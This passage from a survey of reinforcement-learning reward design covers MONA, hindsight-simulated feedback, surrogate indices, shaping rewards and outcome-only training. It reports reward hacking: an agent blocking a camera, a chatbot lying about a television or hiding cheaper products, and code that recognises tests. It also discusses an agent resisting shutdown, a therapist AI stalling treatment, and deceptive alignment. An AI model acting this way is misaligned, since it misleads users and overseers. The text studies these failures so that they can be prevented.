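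Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the optimal policy if the approval equals the value of the next state under that policy. If the approval comes from an expert's value function instead, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

However, both results concern the measured reward, and in Camera Dropbox the policy with the highest measured reward blocks the camera. Training on a perfect forecast of that reward would teach the agent to block the camera even under MONA. MONA is safer only if the overseer approves of actions because they help a plan the overseer understands and wants.

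That restriction also excludes good plans. Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's 37th would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the overseer wouldn't have approved of it. A rough example shows when the restriction is still worthwhile. An agent has a familiar plan worth 0.6 and a strange plan with a measured return of 0.9. The overseer expects the strange plan to fail, so MONA learns the familiar one, while ordinary reinforcement learning learns the strange one. If the strange plan's return is real with probability p and the plan is otherwise worth 0, ordinary reinforcement learning does better on average when 0.9p > 0.6, or p > 2/3. If the plan has a value of −1 when its return isn't real, p has to be above 0.84, and if the value is −10, above 0.97.

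In Go, p is 1 and MONA would only make the agent worse. MONA makes more sense where the reward is easy to game and mistakes are serious. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of the time because they expected that developers could detect and correct reward hacking.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The steps have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

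#### Where the approval comes from

The approval must not depend on the action's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tested this requirement in the loan task by having a frozen model make a decision from each summary and using the result of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, because the frozen model responded to the summary's tone. Step scores based on rollouts, such as Math-Shepherd's, also depend on outcomes, so they don't provide MONA's protection.

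Approval is safest when the overseer bases it on whether the action would help them finish the task personally. But this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continues the task, since people can judge many plans they couldn't have made themselves.

An overseer could also rely on a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. This can backfire in the loan task, because traders who notice the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why it works.

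Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it belonged to reward hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. The table gives percentages of attempts.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
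|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 7.7 |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0 | 11.9 |

Heath took the first two rows from data that the original team had released, so they aren't an independent replication. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent did neither the task nor the hack in 88% of attempts, so it may have avoided hacking only because it had learned so little. The learned approval also relied on a classifier that detects hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking. Whether MONA works with a realistic overseer is still unknown.

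### Ratings given before the consequences

Chatbot users often rate a conversation as soon as it ends, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) can train a model on such ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these users have to predict how things will turn out, and that the chatbot can influence their predictions. For example, a shopping assistant may falsely claim that a television has 8K resolution. The customer rates the assistant highly, buys the television and is disappointed later.

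*Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS) shows the rater a simulated outcome before they judge a conversation. After the customer in the conversation decides what to buy, a language model acting as a *world model* simulates the result, such as whether the television meets the customer's requirement. The rater can then take the result into account without waiting for a real purchase and delivery. Training continues as in RLHF.

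#### The experiments

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products. The chatbot knew eight features of each product, but customers had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes. For each type of task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 training comparisons, each between two conversations.

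The *true utility* measures how well the customer really did. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy doesn't meet their requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. The table shows results for a chatbot based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained with PPO. Ratings range from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Average rating | True utility |
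|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings left customers very satisfied, though they would have been better off buying nothing. Training on simulated outcomes led to lower ratings, but customers benefited on average, with a utility of 0.18, still far below the maximum of 1.

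Liang and colleagues then ran a test with 200 people, using two chatbots based on Llama 3. Participants chatted, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
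| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study used imaginary products and only ten shopping scenarios, but the differences in second rating, utility and regret were large and statistically significant.

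#### When the simulation is wrong

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If it randomly gives the wrong outcome 20% of the time, a customer sees a good outcome 80% of the time with a suitable product and 20% of the time with an unsuitable one. The difference is smaller than with a perfect simulation, but honest advice still earns more reward. Liang and colleagues stress that the chatbot can't exploit such errors by lying, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. This fits the table, where the weaker world model lowered utility by only 0.06.

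Systematic errors in the simulation are more dangerous. If cheap dishwashers never broke down in the simulation, the chatbot would learn to recommend them, and the raters would never discover the error. Outcomes in the experiment were also easy to simulate, because a product either met the requirement or didn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough to simulate consequences that develop over several stages.

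Another problem is that the simulation usually covered only the product the customer had bought. In one conversation, two dishwashers had the adjustable racks that the customer wanted, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one and said that nothing else was suitable, so the customer bought it. A rater who saw a simulated outcome would learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. The true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. Hindsight about the chosen product discourages lies about that product, but the chatbot can still gain by hiding better alternatives.

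The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in utility between two policies by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted sum of rewards can't exceed 100. Cutting the sum off after 100 steps can cause an error of up to about 37, compared with about 0.004 after 1,000 steps.

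Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback in general because it makes the reward depend on outcomes again. Their loan experiment shows how that can go wrong, but the measured outcome there was a bad target because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. In the shop, the immediate rating was the bad target, and the outcome was what the customer wanted. Hindsight feedback is therefore safer when good outcomes are easy to tell from bad ones, but if the agent could fake the outcome, it is safer to approve actions in advance.

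### Short-term measures of long-term outcomes

Companies that run apps and websites often need to predict the long-run effect of a change before they can measure it. They typically try the change in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a simple forecast called an "autosurrogate". It uses the short-run effect on a metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor, to estimate the long-run effect on the same metric. If a new version raises viewing by 2% in the first week and such effects have usually halved over time, the forecast is 1%.

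Athey and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2019, the *surrogate index*, which can combine many short-term measures. As *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) explains, the index is

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the average long-term outcome Y among people with short-term measures S and initial characteristics X. Analysts estimate it from older data in which Y is already known. They then calculate the index for everyone in a new experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the forecast effect.

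For example, a streaming service wants to know whether a new recommender will keep more subscribers for a year. In older data, 80% of people who finished a series in their first month stayed for the year, compared with 50% of the others. In an experiment, 40% finish a series in their first month with the old recommender and 50% with the new one. The predicted share who stay for the year is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62 with the old recommender and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 with the new one, so the service expects the new recommender to keep 3 percentage points more of its subscribers.

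The key assumption, *surrogacy*, is that knowing which version a person used doesn't help predict Y once S and X are known. In the example, people who finish a series must be equally likely to stay whichever recommender they had. The method also needs random assignment, or something equivalent, and the relationship between S, X and Y must be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

If these assumptions hold, the index can detect an effect with less data than the long-term outcome can, because, as *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains, it discards irrelevant variation in that outcome. In the example, the outcome is 1 if a person stays and 0 if they don't, with a variance of about 0.24, while the index is 0.5 or 0.8, with a variance of about 0.02. Detecting the same 3-point effect therefore takes about a tenth as many people, provided the index is accurate. Here, a short-term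 measure works much like the halfway inspection on Emadi's production line.

#### How well it has worked

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) applied the method to experiments at Netflix. It measured *recall*, the share of worthwhile changes that the forecasts identify. Under fairly reasonable assumptions, recall was high enough that running more short tests was better than running fewer long ones. As an invented example, suppose a direct test takes eight weeks and finds every good change, while a surrogate test takes two weeks and finds 80% of them. In eight weeks, the company can run four surrogate tests and find 3.2 times as many good changes on average, though it may also adopt some bad ones.

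Netflix's experiments compared versions that people had designed and didn't use the index to train a recommender. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* comes closer to that, because it used the index to learn a policy for whom to target. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. The policy learned from the index improved on the existing one, but policies learned directly from one to six months of revenue didn't detectably improve on it.

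#### When the measure moves but the outcome doesn't

The streaming forecast fails if the new recommender gets people to finish a series without making them like the service more. It might recommend more short series with cliffhangers. If the extra 10% who finish a series are still only 50% likely to stay, 62% of subscribers stay with either recommender, so the true effect is zero, but the forecast is still 3 points. If the cliffhangers also annoy people and make everyone 2 points less likely to stay, the service loses subscribers even though the index rises.

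*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term *surrogate paradox* for such a reversal, in which short-term engagement rises but long-term retention falls. It distinguishes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the short-term measures, as the annoyance does. Adding measures can help with this, for instance by recording complaints as well as viewing. Second, something unobserved may influence both the measure and the outcome. People who already love television may finish more series and also keep their subscriptions longer, so persuading someone else to finish a series won't have the same effect. Adding measures doesn't necessarily solve this problem.

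Training a recommender on the index makes both failures more likely. An A/B test evaluates a few versions, while reinforcement learning can try many policies and reinforces whatever raises the index, including cliffhangers that don't keep anyone subscribed. This problem won't show up in the index, which gives the same score to everyone with the same viewing record and initial characteristics.

Past experiments can partly check whether a short-term measure predicts the long-term outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) studies how to use many experiments with small effects when the short-term measures and the outcome share hidden causes. Each experiment assigns people at random, so television lovers are about equally common in both groups. If the versions that raised viewing usually kept more subscribers too, higher viewing is better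 evidence of a real benefit. But this evidence covers only the ways those versions raised viewing, and a recommender in training may raise it in a new way.

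## How shaping rewards change what the agent pursues

An agent that is rewarded for steps towards a goal may learn to repeat the steps and never reach the goal. In an early case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) says that the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, and that it learned to ride in circles. Each circle takes the bicycle both towards the goal and away from it, so the agent gains from circling only if it loses less reward by moving away than it gets by moving closer.

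OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) traces the circling to the reward for hitting targets, a shaping reward that was not potential-based. The score had presumably caused no trouble with human players because most of them wanted to finish the race anyway.

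Step rewards written by a language model can also draw the agent away from its task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write step rewards for a set of grid tasks. In one task, DoorKey, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, fifty steps forward earn the same amount, and the agent can take them without looking for the key.

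### A small payment for a means

In these cases the agent could easily collect the step reward indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small reward of this kind can ruin the result. They distinguish *terminal goals*, which a person wants for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which the person wants because they lead to something else. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. An assistant that mistakes this instrumental goal for a terminal one will serve more vegetables to a person who would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

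Rewarding an agent for a means to its goal can be harmful, even though it encourages the agent to work as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state task in which they leave two numbers open. In the version below, the reward at the goal is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
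| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which works 1% of the time |
| Intermediate | −1 | Stay, or move on to the goal |
| Goal | 20 | Return to the common state |

The task never ends, so the measure of success is the average reward per step. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

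Now suppose the designer changes the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to 1 to encourage the agent to pass through it. This is only a twentieth of the reward at the goal. A round trip now earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the intermediate state has the same effect.

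The general result concerns proxies that mix the true reward r with the value function of the best policy, V*:

(1 − β) r + β V*.

Because the task never ends, V* measures how much more reward the agent can expect from one state than from another. If the common state counts as 0, V* is about 18.6 in the intermediate state and 19.8 at the goal. These values are close because the goal is one step from the intermediate state. With these numbers, the agent stays in the intermediate state once β exceeds about 0.06. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small β is, the best policy for the proxy is the worst one for the true reward if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough.

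They identify two conditions that make a task sensitive to this mistake:

- some state has a high reward, but the agent can't visit it often;
- some other state has a high value and the agent can visit it often, but its own reward is well below average.

The proof covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think real proxies are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. But the conditions are easy to recognise elsewhere, as in their hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. If the therapist's reward includes some credit for each short success, it loses future reward when a cured patient leaves. It can get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and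 never making it harder.

Similarly, if a person wants the agent to shut itself down, and the agent receives reward for steps towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

#### Paying for the change in value

The agent in the three-state task gets stuck because the proxy rewards it for being in a valuable state. Potential-based shaping rewards only the change in value. With V* as the potential and no discounting, the agent gets 18.6 for entering the intermediate state, 0 for staying there, 1.2 for moving on to the goal and −19.8 for returning to the common state. These shaping rewards sum to zero over a round trip, so the round trip still averages 0.19, and staying in the intermediate state still yields −1 per step.

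Rewards for actions raise a problem similar to that of the plain bonus described earlier. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox considers a grid where the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. Suppose each move towards the goal earns 1 and any other move earns 0. The agent then gains by stepping back and forth and never arriving. Subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this. Moves towards the goal now earn 0 and other moves earn −1, so the agent does best by going straight there. Both versions rank the actions at each step in the same way, but adding a constant to every step's reward favours longer attempts if the constant is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

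Knox still counts the corrected version as misaligned because it depends on the designer knowing which moves lead to the goal. If the goal moves, the rewards still favor moves toward its old location. A reward of −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal avoids this, because the return is then the negative of the number of steps taken.

The corrected version resembles the advantage under the best policy. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others that used this advantage as the reward. The exact advantage preserved the best policies, but agents trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly. Rewarding improvement removes the incentive to wait in the three-state task, but errors in measuring the improvement can cause other problems.

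### Rewards learned from people's choices

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. That is plausible if a person watches whole races, but a common way of learning rewards from people can also reward steps toward a goal as if they were the goal.

In this method, a person compares two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. The algorithm then looks for a reward function that makes the person's choices likely, assuming that

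P(person chooses clip A) = σ(total reward in A − total reward in B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula leaves out what happens after the clip ends. A person who sees the agent stop one step from the goal in one clip and far from it in the other will probably choose the first, even if neither clip contains any reward.

Marklund and colleagues model such a person by adding V* of the last state to each clip's total, while the algorithm keeps using the formula above. If each comparison shows two single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals V*, apart from a constant. In the three-state task, staying in the intermediate state would then earn about 18.6 per step, and round trips only about 0.38. With a 1% chance of leaving the common state, the agent chooses the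 worst policy whenever the true reward at the goal is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect the same outcome.

The model assumes that people know each state's exact value, which they don't. Even people who judge values imperfectly would introduce some of the same error if they prefer promising states, and the three-state task shows that a small error can be enough to change what the agent pursues.

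Experiments with two Atari games give some evidence outside the theory. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and it learned to stay on the top rung indefinitely. This fits both conditions, because the agent can't return to the goal, where the game ends, but can remain on the ladder. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. It occasionally jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues infer that the learned reward function also gave reward for nearly catching the suspect. They treat this as a separate fault, so Private Eye is less clear evidence than Montezuma's Revenge.

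#### How strict a safe proxy would have to be

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if an agent could switch from one policy to another and gain proxy reward but lose true reward. They prove that if the agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. Potential-based shaping is safe by this standard because, under its assumptions, it doesn't change the ranking.

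This standard is very demanding. If the reward in the intermediate state is only 0.1, round trips are still the best policy under the proxy, at about 0.197 per step, so an agent that optimises the proxy perfectly behaves well. But the proxy and the true reward are still a hackable pair, because waiting in the intermediate state scores higher than waiting in the common state under the proxy and lower under the true reward. An agent that had not yet learned about the goal could get worse by switching from waiting in the common state to waiting in the intermediate state.

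Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative because it considers every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to produce them. If the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Their result is therefore a reason to distrust a proxy that nobody has checked, but it doesn't predict how often training on one will fail.

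### How designers choose rewards

Knox and four co-authors reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. Their test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. People would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison gave the crashing car a higher return. In Knox's illustration, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing, for a return of 3, while the parked car gets 0. One of the published reward functions gave a car 1 per step at the top permitted speed of 80 km/h and subtracted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at that speed offset a crash.

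A safe arrival would usually earn more, so the fault matters most for an agent that can't yet drive safely. A reward function can also pass the test and still reward unsafe driving. One of the two that passed gave 1 for crossing an intersection and subtracted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each step. Ignoring the per-step penalty, an agent gains on average from crossing as long as it crashes in fewer than one in eleven attempts.

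Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane. The reviewers examined eight of these in full. None separated the shaping from the true reward or used a recognised method of keeping the best policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged using shaping. Knox recommends writing a reward for the outcome first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then plot both returns during training and notice if the shaped return rises while the true return falls.

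#### Trial and error

Designers usually try a reward function, look at what the agent learns and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. The method can hide mistakes, because a flawed reward may happen to work with the algorithm the designer is using.

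Booth and colleagues used a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such functions with different discount factors and learning rates. The rankings of the reward functions under different settings were almost unrelated, so a function that worked well with one discount factor could be among the worst with another.

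Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward function for the same task. 68% of the experts fitted the reward too closely to their algorithm or settings. One participant tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with one algorithm, but later settled on a reward function that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. More seriously, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did not do the task properly.

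Knox reports that 83% of the participants scored each situation by how desirable it seemed, without working out how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking looks reasonable, but in the harder layout, where the food is 15 steps from the water, an agent earns more by never eating. Even a lucky round trip earns about 15 × 0.3 on the way to the food, 10 for about ten steps of eating and −15 on the thirsty walk back, for a total of −0.5 over 40 steps. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns about 7 in the same time, even if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. In the easier layout, where the food is only 5 steps from the water, going for food is worthwhile, so a designer who tested only that layout might not notice the problem.

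#### Rewards written by language models

Using a language model to automate the trial and error of designing shaping rewards gives mixed results. On an 8 × 8 version of DoorKey, Wang, Tang and colleagues found that agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 58.3% with a reward function that a language model wrote in one attempt. The standard deviation over ten runs was 47 percentage points, so most runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. When the model received warnings about common faults and could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs, the success rate rose to 97.6%.

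The warnings made a large difference on KeyCorridor, another grid task. Revision reached 86.7% with them, but only 11.5% when the language model was given the success rate and average reward without a description of typical faults. Revision with a fixed list of faults, but no diagnosis of the particular reward function, reached 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, the model had the same list from the start whether or not it could revise, and none of six tests, with three language models on two tasks, showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

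Detecting the fault automatically is also difficult. One warning appeared when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. Walking in circles would produce these figures, but so can being halfway through learning a useful subgoal. Without this warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, although each figure comes from only three runs.

### Whether a rewarded means becomes a lasting goal

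Once training stops, the agent's policy is fixed, so an agent that learned to stay on the ladder will stay there even without a reward. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) make a stronger claim about future systems. They expect capable systems to represent outcomes internally and plan towards some of them, even in unfamiliar situations. They call those outcomes the system's goals, and argue that a system is more likely to learn a goal that consistently coincided with reward during training.

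A means to an end can also meet this condition. Ngo and colleagues give the example of acquiring resources, which helps with so many tasks that training might reinforce it almost everywhere. They compare this with human evolution, in which social approval helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. People now seek approval for its own sake, sometimes from millions of strangers.

The most direct evidence cited is a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes that each required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so it was always worth picking up another key. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. This shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, even if the means was never rewarded directly. A shaping reward for each key would have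 tied keys more closely to reward and probably strengthened the habit, but the experiment didn't test that.

The agent may have learned only to pick up any key it saw, which would produce the same behaviour in a small grid, so the experiment doesn't show that it was planning to own keys. Ngo and colleagues call it an important open question how far existing systems plan towards goals of this kind. Some networks do show evidence of abilities that such planning requires. In a network trained to play Capture the Flag, researchers found single neurons that responded when somebody took the agent's flag, though a network can represent an event without pursuing it. Other networks form internal maps that help them plan routes.

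There is also evidence that further training can remove a learned habit. MONA removed a camera-blocking habit, and Behboudian and colleagues' agents recovered from misleading advice as it faded out. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on a wider range of tasks would break many accidental links between means and reward.

Ngo and colleagues reply that a sufficiently capable system could recognise that it is in training. If it had a long-term goal of its own, it could behave as its trainers wanted so that they would deploy it and training would not change its goal. They call this *deceptive alignment*. The small agents in the experiments above could not do this, so their results don't settle the question. Ngo and colleagues present their argument as a conceptual analysis with many informal steps and ask for experiments to test it. For now, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim,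 that an agent can keep pursuing a means in situations where it is no longer useful. It is much less clear that the agent would keep pursuing it if training continued on the right reward.

### The case for a reward that differs from the goal

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to say what they want achieved, not how. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto depart from this advice in the same book when they give one of their agents a bonus for exploration. Such departures make sense because the reward that best describes the goal isn't always the one from which a limited learner learns most.

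Singh, Lewis and Barto made this argument in 2009, in a paper that asked where rewards come from. They separated the designer's measure of success, M, from the reward r that the agent receives. For a particular learner D, the *optimal reward* is the r that maximises

the average of M over attempts by the policy that D learns from r.

If D always found the best policy for whatever reward it received, no other reward would work better than M. But real learners have limited time, memory and foresight, so a different reward can help them learn more. For example, an agent that chooses each step of the ten-step chain by coin flip has only a 9% chance of succeeding even once in a hundred attempts. A bonus for each right step gives it something to learn from right away.

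In a version of Hungry Thirsty without a time limit, the best reward function Singh and colleagues found gave the agent −0.05 per step when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. Drinking raises a hungry agent's reward by 0.04, so the function encourages drinking as a means to eating. Unlike the participant's version, it doesn't make waiting by the water attractive, because a hungry agent receives a small negative reward at every step even when it isn't thirsty.

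A 2010 follow-up, co-authored by Sorg, extended the idea to evolution. According to Marklund and colleagues' summary of this work, evolved rewards often include means as well as ends because this speeds up learning. Biologists give a similar explanation for why animals are born with a desire for food and play, which are only indirectly related to reproductive success.

Wang, Tang and colleagues found that shaping can help a lot, but doesn't always. Agents given hand-written and hand-tuned bonuses solved the 8 × 8 DoorKey task every time, while agents given only the final reward solved it 2.3% of the time. In FourRooms, where the agent must navigate several rooms, success fell from 27.2% without shaping to 17.7% with hand-written rewards.

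The optimal reward also depends on the learner, as Booth and colleagues' shifting rankings suggest. In the three-state task, an agent that considers only the next reward never tries to leave the common state, because the intermediate state gives a reward of -1. If the intermediate state gives 1 instead, the agent behaves optimally: it tries to reach that state, then moves on to the goal because the reward there is 20. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also behaves optimally with this change. But an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 looks far enough ahead to find that staying in the intermediate state earns more, so it never leaves.

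*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) reports experiments in which an agent's behaviour changed in kind and its true reward fell sharply once its capability passed certain thresholds. According to Skalse and colleagues, the study used hand-made proxies and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. A reward tuned to help a weak learner may therefore be unsafe with a stronger one.

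## Training on the final result alone

If a designer rewards only the final result, the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. But a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information on average, as much as a fair coin flip, and it reaches that maximum only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is 0.47 bits per attempt, and at 1% or 99% it is 0.08. An agent that chooses by coin flip on the ten-step chain gets about 0.011 bits per attempt. A success on that chain reveals all ten right choices at once, but the agent very rarely succeeds.

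Designers can therefore leave out step rewards if something else gives the agent a reasonable mix of successes and failures. The table compares three systems that learned from long attempts. AlphaZero plays board games, OpenAI Five plays the video game Dota 2, and DeepSeek-R1 is a language model for reasoning.

| System | Steps in one attempt | Reward | What made early feedback useful |
|---|---|---|---|
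| AlphaZero | about 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | equally strong opponents and search |
| OpenAI Five | about 20,000 actions | winning, plus 20 other kinds of event | equally strong opponents and step rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 12,000 tokens on a competition maths problem | correct answers and format, with other rewards later | a pretrained model that already solved some problems |

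### AlphaZero: equal opponents and search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero knew the rules but started from random play, and it got no reward for capturing pieces or reaching good positions. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever moves they try, so the results don't show which moves are better. AlphaZero played against itself, so every game that wasn't a draw gave it both a win and a loss to learn from.

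Suppose two coin-flipping agents each make one attempt at the chain, and the one that gets further wins. On any chain of more than a few steps, about two thirds of these contests have a winner. If both agents choose correctly 90% of the time, 83% of contests on a ten-step chain have a winner. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the results stay informative until both play almost perfectly. However, this works only because an agent can win without reaching the end. Tasks such as proving a theorem or repairing software have no opponent.

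AlphaZero also got much more feedback per game than the single result suggests. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that looked promising or that it had rarely tried. The number of simulations that went through each move gave a new set of probabilities, π. After the game, with final result z, training adjusted the network to reduce

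(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters. Reducing (z − v)² moves the prediction for every position towards the final result, as in Monte Carlo learning. Reducing −π · log p makes the network more likely to choose the moves that the search preferred. The network therefore had a target for every move, although the game gave only one reward.

This kind of search needs a simulator in which the program can try moves and take them back. AlphaZero also needed a lot of games. In nine hours it trained on 44 million games of chess, generated by 5,000 specialised processors. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of the 100 games in a match against it.

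### OpenAI Five: shaped rewards and a longer view

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps. Their system, OpenAI Five, chose its actions with a neural network, without searching ahead. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

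Berner and colleagues added step rewards because they expected credit assignment to be too hard with only a win or a loss to learn from. Each hero got 5 when the team won, 6 when the team destroyed a barracks and 0.006 for each unit of gold the hero collected, and lost 1 for dying. These events are far more common late in the game, so every reward except the one for winning shrank by 40% every ten minutes. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth about 1.3 and a win was still worth 5. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but point out that its guarantees don't apply. The agent still beat the world champions 2–0 in 2019.

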